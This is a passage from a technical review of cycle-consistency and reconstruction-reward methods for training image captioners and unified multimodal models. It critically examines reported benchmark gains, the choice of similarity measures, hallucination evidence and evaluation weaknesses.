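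Running this procedure on every new image takes a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues trained a version called RICO-Flash that writes the improved caption directly. They applied DPO to Qwen2-VL, using the final caption in each pair as the preferred one and the first as the rejected one. Krestenitis and colleagues report that there were 10,000 pairs. Choosing the pairs this way assumes that GPT-4o's revision improved the caption, which Wang and colleagues say was true in most cases.

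Preference pairs can also be used to train a separate reward model, such as Bahng and colleagues' CycleReward, which scores a caption against an image without redrawing anything. With 477 million parameters, it runs much faster than an image generator. It is trained to score the preferred caption in each pair above the rejected one. When Bahng and colleagues instead trained the model to predict the similarity score, its accuracy on DetailCaps-4870, a benchmark of detailed captions, fell from 58.02 to 41.87. Accuracy here means how often a method ranks two captions in the same order as the average rating from three large vision-language models.

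CycleReward also did better than the similarity scores that had supplied its training pairs, with its best version reaching 60.50 on DetailCaps-4870, compared with 56.46 for the raw score. Random variation between generated images explains only part of this difference, because averaging the raw score over more images stopped helping after about five and never closed the gap. The generator also makes systematic mistakes. A reward model that sees the original image and the caption directly doesn't have to repeat each mistake, because it can learn more generally which captions fit.

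Bahng and colleagues compared the raw score with preferences between detailed captions in two existing datasets, using 1,000 pairs from each. The score agreed with the recorded preference in 58.6% and 61.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o did about equally well, at 61.3% and 60.0%. CycleCap uses the raw score as its reward, so its reward often favors the worse of two captions. Training can still work because any random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of captions, although any systematic errors accumulate.

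### Fixed pairs compared with fresh captions

Krestenitis and colleagues tested the three methods on the same model, Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Method | Training material | CompreCap | CAPability | CapsBench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 61.73 | 70.47 | 74.17 | 3.85 |
| CyclePref | 398,000 pairs | 62.03 | 70.59 | 74.27 | 3.95 |
| RICO-Flash | 10,000 pairs | 62.93 | 68.83 | 75.30 | 3.92 |
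| CycleCap with SD3 | 83,000 images | 63.06 | 72.95 | 76.38 | 4.02 |
| CycleCap with FLUX.1-dev | 83,000 images | 63.64 | 73.73 | 77.25 | 4.02 |

CycleCap scored highest on every benchmark, although with SD3 it led RICO-Flash by only 0.13 points on CompreCap. The gap was widest on CAPability, where RICO-Flash fell below the original model and its score for identifying characters dropped from 54.83 to 48.14.

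When captions are ranked in advance, the dataset contains captions that other models wrote, or that the same model wrote before training. As the captioner improves, these ranked pairs become less relevant to the mistakes it still makes. CycleCap instead scores captions that the current model has just written. If the captioner has learned to mention a stop sign but often gets its position wrong, its new captions will place the sign in different positions, and the reward can correct the error. A fixed pair from CyclePref might only teach it to mention the sign, which it already does.

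This may explain why CyclePref barely helped Qwen2-VL-7B. Bahng and colleagues had seen larger gains when they used DPO on the same pairs to train an older captioner, Qwen-VL-Chat. Its score on DeCapBench, a detailed-captioning benchmark, rose from 26.47 to 30.63. The captions in CyclePrefDB are also at most 77 tokens long, while Qwen2-VL-7B's captions on CompreCap average 385 tokens, so the pairs contain few captions like its own.

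The second difference is that a pair records only which caption scored higher. A gap of 0.01 in similarity counts as much as a gap of 0.30, unless a filter removes the closer pair. GRPO can use the size of each gap within a group of eight. But with two captions per photograph, dividing by the standard deviation always gives advantages of +1 and −1, so GRPO uses only the order, much as DPO does. Krestenitis and colleagues' run with two captions still reached 62.57 on CompreCap and 72.40 on CAPability, well above CyclePref, though its CapsBench score of 74.24 was no better than CyclePref's. The size of the gaps is therefore unlikely to explain most of CycleCap's lead, and fresh captions and different training images are more plausible reasons.

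One experiment helps separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the number of images. Krestenitis and colleagues trained CycleCap on the roughly 7,000 images in CyclePrefDB and compared it with DPO trained on eight randomly chosen pairs per image. CycleCap scored 62.33 to DPO's 61.78 on CompreCap, 71.89 to 71.11 on CAPability, and 74.47 to 74.41 on CapsBench. CycleCap kept a lead on the first two benchmarks, but its lead on CapsBench practically disappeared. A large part of its advantage in the table therefore probably came from having about twelve times as many images. Both methods used settings chosen for CycleCap, so DPO might have done better with settings of its own.

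Krestenitis and colleagues argue that CycleCap avoids the work of building a preference dataset, but whether it saves work overall depends on which steps a developer counts. CyclePref required SD3 to draw about 84,000 pictures, one for each of the 11 captions written for each of 7,600 images. CycleCap required about 664,000 pictures for every captioner it trained. A developer can reuse CyclePref's preference pairs to train any number of captioners without drawing more pictures. But creating those pairs required running 11 captioners, and RICO needed repeated paid calls to GPT-4o.

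Captions from other models can also contain details that the captioner in training would never write. Jia and colleagues tested how GRPO affects the variety of captions, using a reward based on image retrieval instead of reconstruction. The trained model did better than the original when they sampled one caption per image, but the original overtook it when they sampled enough captions and kept the best. This suggests that GRPO makes good captions more frequent but narrows the range of captions. They did not test CycleCap, but it also uses GRPO.

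The two approaches can also be combined. When Krestenitis and colleagues applied CycleCap with SD3 to RICO-Flash, the resulting model scored 63.85 on CompreCap and 77.72 on CapsBench, higher than either method alone with SD3 or FLUX.1-dev. The CAPability score recovered from 68.83 to 73.49.

The size of all these reported gains depends on the test prompts and judges. In Wang and colleagues' own evaluation, RICO-Flash raised Qwen2-VL's CapsBench score by 13.3 points, from 42.0 to 55.3. Krestenitis and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.1 points for the same method, from a starting score of 74.17. Part of the difference may come from the language model that judged the captions. The captioning prompt probably matters too, since Qwen2-VL scored 46.0 in Wang and colleagues' tests with a different prompt and no refinement. If a prompt already gets a long, detailed caption from the original model,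 fine-tuning has less to add. Krestenitis and colleagues do not report the original models' scores with CycleCap's detailed training prompt, which would show how much of the improvement a developer could get without training.

### What each similarity measure compares

The similarity measure determines which differences between the pictures affect the reward. Suppose the original picture shows a gold car next to a stop sign, and the generator draws two pictures from two different captions of it. The first has the gold car and the sign but swaps their positions. The second has a brown car in the right place and no sign. A measure that compares the pictures position by position may score the second higher, while one that compares general content will probably score the first higher.

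LPIPS passes both pictures through a network trained to classify images and compares the network's responses at matching positions, from simple edges in the early layers to larger patterns in the later ones. Human judgements determine how much each kind of response counts. People mostly judged small image patches and versions distorted by, for example, blur or noise, which left everything roughly in place. LPIPS works well for that task, but a redrawn picture almost never lines up with the original.

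CLIP turns each picture into one embedding. It was trained to make an image's embedding resemble that of the accompanying text, so the embedding preserves the kind of content that people mention in web captions. It is much less sensitive to exact positions, numbers of objects and small details, which such captions often omit. A picture of two cars and a picture of three cars may therefore have nearly the same embedding.

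DINO also produces one embedding per image, but it was trained without text. Its training made the embeddings of different crops and recoloured versions of the same image similar. The embedding therefore represents the shapes, textures and parts of objects, including some that people rarely name. It can distinguish different car models where CLIP's embedding mainly reflects that both are cars. But the training also made DINO's embedding insensitive to framing and, to some extent, to colour, so a correct colour in a caption may increase the reward less than it should.

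DreamSim was trained on human comparisons of pictures that usually showed the same kind of scene but differed in layout, pose or colour, so it responds to both what is in a picture and how it is arranged. Two pictures don't have to line up exactly for it to rate them as similar. According to Bahng and colleagues, it often rates pictures with similar foregrounds as closer than pictures with similar backgrounds, so a captioner may earn little reward for describing the background accurately.

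| Measure | Responds mainly to | Largely ignores |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Edges, textures and colours at matching positions | Whether an object that has moved is the same object |
| CLIP | Content that a web caption might mention | Exact positions, numbers and fine detail |
| DINO | Shapes, textures and parts of objects | Framing and some changes of colour |
| DreamSim | Main objects, their appearance and the overall layout | Much of the background when the foregrounds match |

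CLIP, DINO and DreamSim also usually shrink pictures to a few hundred pixels on each side before comparing them. This makes small lettering and distant faces impossible to make out, so describing them correctly has almost no effect on the reward, even if the generator draws them perfectly.

### Changing the measure and the generator

Krestenitis and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B with three of these measures, leaving out DINO:

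| Reward | CompreCap object coverage | CompreCap overall | CapsBench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.10 | 59.35 | 69.70 | 3.63 |
| LPIPS | 74.21 | 59.70 | 64.05 | 3.49 |
| CLIP | 73.96 | 60.58 | 71.16 | 3.94 |
| DreamSim | 76.94 | 62.09 | 72.11 | 3.71 |

Training with LPIPS made the captioner worse overall. Its CapsBench score fell by 5.65 points, more than twice the gain from DreamSim, and its MMHal score also fell. Object coverage rose by about a point, so the captioner mentioned more of the annotated objects even though its captions supported fewer correct answers about the images. These results contradict Krestenitis and colleagues' description of their method as robust to different similarity measures.

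LPIPS's sensitivity to position is a likely explanation. If the generator places the car slightly to one side, the LPIPS score changes at every edge of the car, and a caption can control the car's position only roughly. Much of the difference in score between eight captions of the same photograph then reflects where the generator happened to place objects. GRPO's normalisation amplifies these differences too.

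Training with DreamSim produced better captions, particularly in object coverage, while training with CLIP produced the highest MMHal score, at 3.94 compared with 3.71. CLIP's higher score might be because it gives little credit for fine visual detail, which encourages less guessing about it. But the difference is based on 96 questions and could partly be chance.

Bahng and colleagues found a similar order when they used the measures to rank captions for CycleReward. The model scored 58.02 on DetailCaps-4870 with DreamSim, 57.90 with CLIP and 53.16 with LPIPS. DreamSim and CLIP were thus practically equal when used for ranking, whereas DreamSim led CLIP by 1.5 points on CompreCap when used in training. This may be because the captions in CyclePrefDB came from very different captioners, so even a coarse measure was usually enough to identify the better one. Eight captions from the same model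 differ much less, so ranking them takes a finer measure.

Changing the generator made less difference. Krestenitis and colleagues replaced SD3 with FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX that generates an image in fewer steps. Qwen2-VL-2B trained with FLUX.1-schnell scored 62.14 on CompreCap and 72.18 on CapsBench, compared with 62.09 and 72.11 with SD3. Its MMHal score was slightly lower, at 3.65 rather than 3.71. A developer could therefore choose a faster generator with little apparent loss.

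On the three captioning benchmarks, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 0.6 to 0.9 points higher when trained with the slower FLUX.1-dev than with SD3. Krestenitis and colleagues expect their method to improve further as generators do. This comparison supports that, but it is a single pair of runs. Bahng and colleagues' results show that a newer generator isn't always better. When they built CycleReward for ranking captions, SD3 scored 58.02, compared with 56.54 for FLUX.1-schnell and 56.42 for SDXL-Turbo, another fast generator.

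The generators may also differ in how much of a caption they can use. Bahng and colleagues report a 77-token limit for SD3 and shortened all their captions to fit it. Wang and colleagues chose FLUX.1-dev partly because its text encoder, T5, accepts longer prompts. If a 77-token limit applied in CycleCap, the last four-fifths of a 385-token caption could not affect the picture, so a false statement there would not lower the reward. But SD3 can also use a T5 encoder, and Krestenitis and colleagues, who ran SD3 with default settings, don't report how much of each caption it received.

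The evidence about this limit is mixed. The limit could explain why FLUX.1-dev helped the 7B model. However, the 2B model's captions also averaged more than 200 tokens on CompreCap, and there FLUX.1-schnell brought almost no improvement over SD3. Training with the same generator but different caption lengths would settle the question.

### What the longer sample captions add

Krestenitis and colleagues published several captions from Qwen2-VL-7B before and after fine-tuning. They describe the new captions as noticeably denser and more accurate. Some of the additions are visual details that the reward should encourage, such as the birds' blue heads, a hazy sky and scattered trees in a caption of guinea fowl.

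Other additions are guesses. A caption of a snorkeller originally mentioned "a person" in a wetsuit, fins and mask. After fine-tuning, the person "appears to be a woman with long hair tied back". In a night scene, a man in a red suit becomes "possibly a villain or a charismatic leader". A woman in a forest now seems to be in "a contemplative or serious mood", and the dim light suggests early morning or late afternoon. A photograph can't establish most of these details. They may still raise the reward, because a generator given "villain" or "late afternoon" may produce an expression or lighting closer to the original.

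Some captions of the same image contradict each other. The original model describes a bridegroom in a car as holding a small object in his right hand, perhaps a camera, while the fine-tuned model describes him as pointing upwards with that hand. In the forest picture, the original model and RICO-Flash mention a wooden bench, CyclePref mentions a wooden structure and a staircase, and CycleCap mentions a fence or railing. These descriptions can't all be right, so a confident detail in a longer caption isn't evidence that the caption is more accurate. DreamSim tends to give the background less weight, so it may not reliably correct an error about a bench behind a woman whose face and clothes match the original image.

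The additions also include sentences with almost no visual content. The snorkelling caption grows from about 90 words to about 260 and ends with a remark on the connection between people and nature. A generator can redraw the reef without that remark, but GRPO can still reinforce it along with the rest of a successful caption.

This example's length isn't typical. On CompreCap, the 7B model's captions averaged 384.56 tokens before fine-tuning and 385.23 afterwards, so extra length can't explain its higher score there. The 2B model's captions became slightly shorter. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's captions, however, grew from 176 to 199 tokens. That model also made the largest gains on the three captioning benchmarks, and some of its improvement may come from the longer captions.

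### What the hallucination scores can show

CycleCap trains models only to write captions, while MMHal tests their answers to questions. The higher scores therefore show that the training did not make the models invent more when answering these questions, and may have made them invent less. The scores don't measure how many false statements the new captions contain. A model can correctly count the boats in a harbour when asked and still mention a boat that isn't there when describing the whole scene.

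The test is also small, with only 96 questions. The 7B model's average gain of 0.17 points is about 16 points in total, which four answers improving from 2 to 6 would produce. Krestenitis and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times, which reduces the effect of random variation in the judge's scores but doesn't make up for the small number of questions. The scale also combines accuracy with how informative and well-reasoned an answer is, so a fuller answer can score higher without correcting any hallucination.

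Results were less consistent on a second test, HallusionBench, whose questions are designed to expose errors from visual illusions or misleading prior knowledge. The score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 57.51 to 56.04, though it had made the largest gain on MMHal. The other three models improved by between 0.4 and 2.1 points. Together, the results on the two benchmarks don't suggest a general increase in hallucination, but they are only weak evidence of a decrease.

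The captioning benchmarks detect some false statements, such as a caption that gives an annotated object the wrong colour. They are less likely to detect an invented object, because their annotations and questions cover only selected parts of an image.

Experiments with similar rewards give some reason to worry that captions will become less accurate. Bahng and colleagues generated 250 captions per image and used CycleReward to choose the best. The chosen captions were detailed and fairly accurate, but less accurate than those chosen by VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to judge whether a caption fits the image. VQAScore tended to choose captions with much less detail. *No Detail Left Behind* reports a stronger effect. Fine-tuning with a reward for captions that can retrieve the original image from a collection tended to make captions less faithful.

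Wang and colleagues tested RICO more directly with Amber, a benchmark for hallucinations in the descriptions themselves. RICO-Flash raised Qwen2-VL's overall score from 59.7 to 60.6. Krestenitis and colleagues did not run a comparable test on CycleCap's captions.

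## Training the captioner and the image generator together

CycleCap keeps its image generator fixed. If Stable Diffusion 3 can't draw exactly four boats in a harbour, a caption that counts them correctly gets no extra reward, however long the captioner trains. Training the generator as well could remove this limit, and the same reward can train both models, because a closer match with the original suggests a better caption, a better drawing or both.

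Yan, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this with unified multimodal models, which both describe and generate images. Their method, Unified-GRPO, is presented in *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders*. It treats the model as an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it from the compressed version, which here is a caption. They applied the method to two models, UniWorld and Janus-Pro, which differ in how much of the generator the reward can change.

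### A frozen decoder and a shared model

UniWorld consists of a language model that reads images and writes text, and a diffusion decoder that draws. For each photograph, the language model samples four captions. The decoder does not receive the words of a caption directly. Its input is

c = g(h_T)

where h_T is the language model's last hidden state, the numbers it has computed by the end of the caption, and g is a projection that converts them into a form the decoder can use. The reward is the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the original and the redrawn picture. GRPO then updates the language model, while the decoder and CLIP stay frozen.

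The visible text is therefore not the only channel between the captioner and the image generator. A hidden state depends on everything the language model has processed. If the program takes it from the pass in which the model wrote the caption, it also depends on the photograph, and the generator might receive the car's exact shade even though the caption only says "gold". If the program instead feeds the finished caption through the model again without the photograph, the hidden state depends only on the words and the model's weights, which training keeps changing. The published formulas fit either procedure. In both cases, a high reward doesn't guarantee that a different generator could redraw the picture from the words alone.

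This connection also explains how UniWorld can get better at generating images while its decoder stays fixed. A user's prompt passes through the same language model, so changing that model changes what the decoder receives.

Janus-Pro uses one model for both steps instead of a separate decoder of this kind. The model writes the caption token by token, then generates the picture as more tokens. Because it samples image tokens in the same way as words, a policy gradient can train both steps. But both steps share a single reward. If the caption correctly mentions a stop sign but the model draws the sign badly, a low reward makes the good caption less likely along with the bad drawing. Training can distinguish the caption's effect on the reward from the drawing's only over many samples.

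| Model | MMBench | MMMU | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniWorld | 83.5 → 84.8 | 58.6 → 58.2 | 84.0 → 89.0 | 81.2 → 86.4 | 79.0 → 86.1 |
| Janus-Pro | 79.2 → 80.3 | 41.0 → 41.6 | 80.0 → 84.3 | 84.2 → 88.9 | 82.8 → 89.1 |

MMBench and MMMU test understanding with questions about images. GenEval and DPG-Bench test how well generated pictures follow a prompt. Image generation improved by 4 to 5 points on both models, while understanding hardly changed. Yan and colleagues attribute the small gains in understanding to the generators, which can lower a good caption's reward by drawing it badly.

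Training the whole generator with the reward brought no visible advantage. UniWorld, with its frozen decoder, gained slightly more than Janus-Pro on GenEval, DPG-Bench and the reconstruction score. This comparison is rough because the two models differ in many other ways. Training the same model with and without a frozen decoder would be a better test.

### What the generation scores measure

The reconstruction score comes from Unified-Bench, which Yan and colleagues built to measure it. A model captions each of 100 images chosen at random from the LAION-5B collection, then redraws the image from that caption. The score is the average similarity between the original and redrawn images according to CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts.

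Training maximises nearly this same quantity, so a higher score is unsurprising, and a rise in CLIP similarity alone would mean little. UniWorld's similarity rose by 5 points on CLIP, but also by about 10 points on each of the two DINO measures, which were not part of the reward. The redrawn pictures therefore probably became more like the originals.

The trained UniWorld model also scored higher than GPT-4o's image generator, 86.09 to 85.95, but that lead is negligible on 100 images. The supplement to *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* reports a later test with 2,000 images, in which the trained model scored 84.74 and a newer version of OpenAI's generator scored 83.69. OpenAI's generator was ahead on CLIP and DINOv2, and the trained model was ahead on LongCLIP and DINOv3.

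The size of the GenEval gain depends on the prompts. UniWorld's rise from 84 to 89 applies when a language model first rewrites each prompt in more detail. With the original prompts, the score rose from 80 to 86. (The paper's introduction instead gives a starting score of 73, which doesn't match its own results for UniWorld.)

Rewriting the prompts also changes which skills training improves. With the original prompts, almost two-thirds of the gain came from placing objects correctly, where the score rose from 49 to 71. Rewriting alone raised the untrained model's score to 74, and training did not raise it further. Part of what the reward taught the language model may therefore be to spell out short requests, as a prompt rewriter does. With rewritten prompts, the largest gain was in giving each object its own colour, where the score rose from 71 to 84, so training did add something that rewriting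 hadn't.

Two other reported gains may be overstated. The supplement lists a DPG-Bench score of 84.74 for the trained UniWorld model instead of 86.4, which would reduce the gain from 5.2 points to about 3.4. On GenEval++, a harder test with three or more objects per prompt, Yan and colleagues report a rise from 0.296 to 0.475. But GenEval++ comes from the same project as Echo-4o, a set of synthetic images that they added to their roughly 1,000 training photographs. This may have given the trained model an advantage.

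### Losses in reading text

*MMT-Bench* (2024) contains 31,325 multiple-choice questions on 162 tasks, from recognising objects to reading documents. Yan and colleagues used it to test Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the language model in their UniWorld-based system, before and after training. Its average score across 16 groups of tasks rose only from 56.3 to 56.5, but some groups had large gains and others large losses.

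| Group of tasks | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual illusions | 48.4 | 57.6 | +9.2 |
| Spatial localisation | 40.3 | 47.3 | +7.0 |
| Pixel-level perception | 40.8 | 46.6 | +5.8 |
| 3D | 42.5 | 40.0 | −2.5 |
| Text reading | 75.0 | 68.8 | −6.2 |
| Image retrieval | 56.8 | 50.6 | −6.2 |
| Document understanding | 70.0 | 58.4 | −11.6 |

The loss in reading ability may come from the decoder, Stable Diffusion 3, which draws lettering badly. A correct transcription of a sign may therefore get no higher reward than a misspelt one or no transcription at all. The reward for text is then mostly noise, and training on it can damage an ability the model already had, even though the prompt explicitly asked for any text in the image.

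To test this explanation, Yan and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion 3 with Qwen-Image, which draws text more reliably. The scores were then 75.9 for text reading and 70.5 for document understanding, each less than one point above where it had started. This is good evidence that the decoder caused the earlier drop in these scores. It also indicates that a decoder that can draw text isn't enough to make the captioner much better at reading. The result doesn't explain the drop in image retrieval, for which they report no result with Qwen-Image.

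### How far the perception claims hold

Yan and colleagues claim much larger gains in fine-grained perception. On ten tasks from *MMT-Bench*, the average rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. Small-object detection improved from 5% to 45%, and person re-identification (recognising the same person in different pictures) from 15% to 75%.

| Task | Before | After | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-object detection | 5.0 | 45.0 | 27.0 |
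| Transparent-object detection | 15.0 | 45.0 | 29.0 |
| Person re-identification | 15.0 | 75.0 | 26.0 |
| Colour constancy | 28.6 | 42.9 | 48.6 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 32.5 | 56.9 | 36.3 |

The untrained model's scores are suspiciously low, falling below random guessing on five of the ten tasks and on average. Many of its answers may have been in a form the scoring program couldn't use. For example, if the model describes the picture instead of choosing an option, the program may count the answer as wrong. This explanation is more likely than poor image recognition, because a model that gets no useful information from the images should still choose the right option about as often as chance.

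One of the published examples fits this explanation. The model had to describe two skiers and give the number of the region containing the one in yellow, blue, orange and pink. Before training, it wrote a general caption and gave no number. After training, it described both skiers and named the correct region. The untrained model may already have been able to tell the skiers apart. Training included no multiple-choice questions, so better answers of this kind would be a side effect of writing fuller responses.

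Yan and colleagues also seem to have used too few questions. They don't state the number, but on seven of the ten tasks both scores are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 questions, and the scores on the other three fit 7, 9 and 12 questions. *MMT-Bench* averages about 193 questions per task, so they seem to have used roughly a tenth of it for these two models. Other models in the same comparison have scores such as 64.5%, which are impossible with 20 questions.

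If there were 20 questions, the untrained model answered one correctly on small-object detection, and the trained model answered nine. Random guessing would get one or fewer right less than 2% of the time, which again suggests a problem with the answers themselves. It would get nine or more right about 6% of the time, so even the trained model's score is weak evidence that it can find small objects. On person re-identification, the trained model got 15 out of 20 right, far more than guessing would produce, so it can clearly do that task. However, the comparison doesn't establish how much of this ability came from training.

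A fairer test would use all the questions and a prompt that both models answer with a valid choice. The 7-point gain in spatial localisation suggests that some of the improvement may be real, though that gain may also depend on a reduced set of questions.

### Longer captions and disagreeing judges

As the reward rose during training, the captions grew longer. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that the model was describing more of the image. Longer captions can contain more detail, but also padding, and neither the reward nor the length distinguishes the two. Little restrained the growth, since the KL penalty had a weight of one millionth and barely penalized the captioner for departing from its original style. In CycleCap, by contrast, the 7B model's captions stayed at about 385 tokens, though they were already long at the start.

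To assess quality, Yan and colleagues had four commercial language models compare the trained 3B model's captions with those of other models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Compared with | Claude-4.1 | GPT-4o | Grok-4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (untrained) | 76.3 | 99.0 | 67.0 | 63.0 |
| Bagel (7B) | 57.7 | 92.9 | 58.3 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | 47.4 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 21.2 |

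The "cross-judge agreement" that Yan and colleagues report is only partial. All four judges preferred the new captions to those of the untrained model, its 7B version and two unified models, OmniGen2 and Show-o, but they disagreed on whether the new captions were better than Bagel's and GPT-4o's. Against GPT-4o's captions, the win rate ranges from 21.2% to 89.4% depending on the judge. The average is 47.2%, which is close to equal, but it falls to 33.1% without GPT-4o as a judge.

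GPT-4o preferred the trained model's captions in at least 89% of comparisons with each opponent, including GPT-4o itself. This may be because it strongly prefers longer or more detailed captions. It could also have been choosing whichever caption came first, if the trained model's caption was always first. Yan and colleagues don't report varying the order.

The instructions to the judges also favour elaborate captions. The criteria include whether a caption describes textures, lighting and background, uses sophisticated vocabulary, and conveys mood or narrative. Accuracy shares one criterion with comprehensiveness and richness, so a caption that adds a plausible but false detail could win. The high win rates over the untrained model show that the judges found the new captions richer, but are weak evidence about hallucination.

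### Why the visual encoder stayed frozen

CycleCap keeps the visual encoder frozen. Yan and colleagues tried training the encoder, and the redrawn pictures got worse. In their example, two pumpkins and a candle disappeared from the scene. They froze the encoder in all their other experiments. Freezing it has a possible drawback, since a captioner can't mention what its encoder has discarded.

The likely reason is that the language model has learned what each pattern in the encoder's output means. If the encoder changes, the pattern that stood for a pumpkin may no longer do so, and the language model has to relearn its meaning while learning to write better captions. The reward helps little with this because it is only one noisy number per caption, and in this experiment the program compared only four captions of one photograph at a time. A supervised loss gives the encoder far more specific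 feedback.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Yan and colleagues show one example of the collapse and report no scores. A stronger KL penalty or larger batches might have prevented it. Freezing the encoder is still common in this kind of training, so any real gain in perception came from better use of the information the encoder already provided.

### Recovering boxes from a generated picture

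A caption always leaves out part of a photograph. *EchoGen* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from a layout, which contains less information than a photograph. A layout is a list of phrases, each with a box that marks where the object should appear. The model, based on Janus-Pro with 1.5 billion parameters, draws a picture from the layout, then predicts the box for each phrase from the picture. The reward depends on how closely the predicted boxes match the original ones.

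One common measure of the match is intersection over union, or IoU, which divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. Suppose the requested box for the car and the recovered box each have an area of 100, and they share an area of 80. Together they cover 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67. (The formula printed in *EchoGen* defines the reward as the error between the boxes, which would reward bad drawings if GRPO maximised it. The sign is presumably a misprint.)

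This loop needs no photographs during reinforcement learning, because a program can generate the layouts. Zou and colleagues scored the generated images by average precision (AP), which measures how well the objects in a picture match the requested boxes. The model reached an AP of 54.61 after training on layouts from real images and 53.96 after training on random layouts.

Reinforcement learning depended heavily on two earlier stages of training, however. In the first, the model was trained to generate images from layouts and to predict boxes, using about 4 million labelled examples. In the second, it did both in sequence, generating an image from a layout and then predicting the boxes from that image, again with real images as targets for the generated ones. Gumbel-Softmax, an approximation to sampling, allowed the error in the boxes to pass through the image tokens by ordinary backpropagation.

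| Stages completed | AP | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 47.26 | 21.98 |
| Separate tasks, reinforcement learning | 48.01 | 20.32 |
| Separate tasks, supervised round trip | 52.38 | 22.23 |
| All three | 54.61 | 20.12 |

The supervised round trip contributed 5.12 points. Reinforcement learning added 2.23 points when it followed the round trip, but only 0.75 without it. For models that entered the last stage with an AP below 40, reinforcement learning made the results much worse. A loop of this kind can improve the two abilities only if both already work, because when a model's pictures rarely contain the right objects, the recovered boxes are nearly arbitrary and the reward reinforces chance results.

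Zou and colleagues also warn of a shortcut, in which the model maps each layout to arbitrary image tokens as a private code for the boxes. Two results suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale. A separate detector, Grounding-SAM, found the boxes used to calculate AP, so the objects were detectable by a model not used in training. FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, also improved during reinforcement learning. It is unknown whether reinforcement learning improved the model's own ability to find objects, because the comparison of stages covers only image generation.

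### When both tasks share the same weights

When two tasks share one network, training on one can also harm the other, because each update changes weights that both use. *CyCLeGen* (Shan, Shen et al., 2026) shows this with PlanGen, a model that predicts layouts from images and draws images from layouts. After further training on predicting layouts alone, the share of objects PlanGen drew in the right place fell from 92.2% to 88.2%, and colour accuracy fell from 82.7% to 76.9%. Training on drawing alone reduced the AP of its predicted layouts from 27.7 to 8.4. When the training mixed examples of both tasks, AP still fell to 24.3.

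CyCLeGen trains a model in both directions between images and layouts. Starting from an image, the model proposes several layouts and draws a new picture from each. The reward adds the IoU between the proposed and annotated boxes to the CLIP similarity between the new picture and the original. Starting from a layout, the model draws several pictures and predicts the layout of each. This reward combines the IoU between the recovered and requested boxes with HPSv2, a score that predicts which images people prefer. After a supervised warm-up, training alternates between the two directions and uses only 8,000 examples for reinforcement learning.

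| Model | AP | Recall | Correct position | Correct colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGen | 27.7 | 51.6 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without the round trip | 27.8 | 51.6 | 91.7 | 82.5 |
| CyCLeGen | 28.3 | 71.1 | 92.7 | 84.2 |

The second row isolates the effect of the round trip, because that model had the same kind of warm-up but received separate rewards for its layouts and pictures. The round trip accounts for almost all of the increase in recall, the share of annotated objects that the model finds. A layout that omits an object produces a picture without it, so the CLIP reward encourages the model to list every object. AP, which also penalises wrong boxes, hardly changed, so many of the additional boxes were probably inaccurate or badly ranked.

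The gains in image generation are modest, and not every measure improved. HPSv2 rose from 24.50 to 25.96, as expected, since it was part of the reward. FID, which was not part of the reward, worsened from 13.9 to 15.6. People might still prefer the new images, but as a group the images resemble real photographs less closely. Shan and colleagues also mention that strict layouts may limit the variety of the images.

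Shan and colleagues' most striking result is an improvement in captioning, which they present as an emergent ability. CIDEr rose from 37.5 to 57.9 after the supervised warm-up and to 66.5 after reinforcement learning. Much of the first increase may come from learning the dataset's style, because the warm-up included detailed object descriptions from LayoutSAM, which is also the source of the captioning test. The further 8.6 points are more interesting because none of the rewards used in reinforcement learning scored captions.

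### A cycle reward that needs paired images

The word "cycle" does not always mean that training can do without captions. Jiang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, train Janus-Pro with a method called CoRL. It starts from a written prompt, and this is its cycle reward:

R = 1 − LPIPS(real image, generated image) + SPICE(prompt, new caption)

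The first part compares the generated picture with a real photograph paired with the prompt. For the second, a separate captioner, BLIP, describes the generated picture, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in that description with those in the prompt. The calculation requires an image-caption pair. Each of the 22,000 examples for the joint stage contains a photograph from COCO, one of its human captions, and a question about the photograph with the correct answer.

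| Method | Round trip | What each example must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Unified-GRPO | Image → caption → image | An image |
| EchoGen | Layout → image → layout | A layout, which can be random |
| CyCLeGen | Both directions between image and layout | An image with boxes and descriptions |
| CoRL | Prompt → image → caption | An image, its caption, a question and its answer |

In CoRL, a frozen BLIP model captions the generated pictures, so the cycle reward trains only Janus-Pro's image generation. A separate reward for answering questions correctly trains its understanding. In the joint stage, the model produces a picture and an answer together, and CoRL adds up their rewards before calculating one advantage for the pair. A poor picture can therefore become more likely because it accompanied a correct answer. These errors should average out over many groups, but they add noise.

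The cycle reward improved the drawings, raising GenEval from 73.0 to 76.2 on its own. A second reward, for the match between the model's own representations of the prompt and the picture, raised the score to 74.1 on its own and to 77.3 together with the cycle reward. Jiang and colleagues don't test the two halves of the cycle reward, LPIPS and SPICE, separately. The LPIPS half looks questionable, because a correct picture of a gold car next to a stop sign may look nothing like the photograph in the dataset. SPICE doesn't penalise such differences, so it may account for most of the gain.

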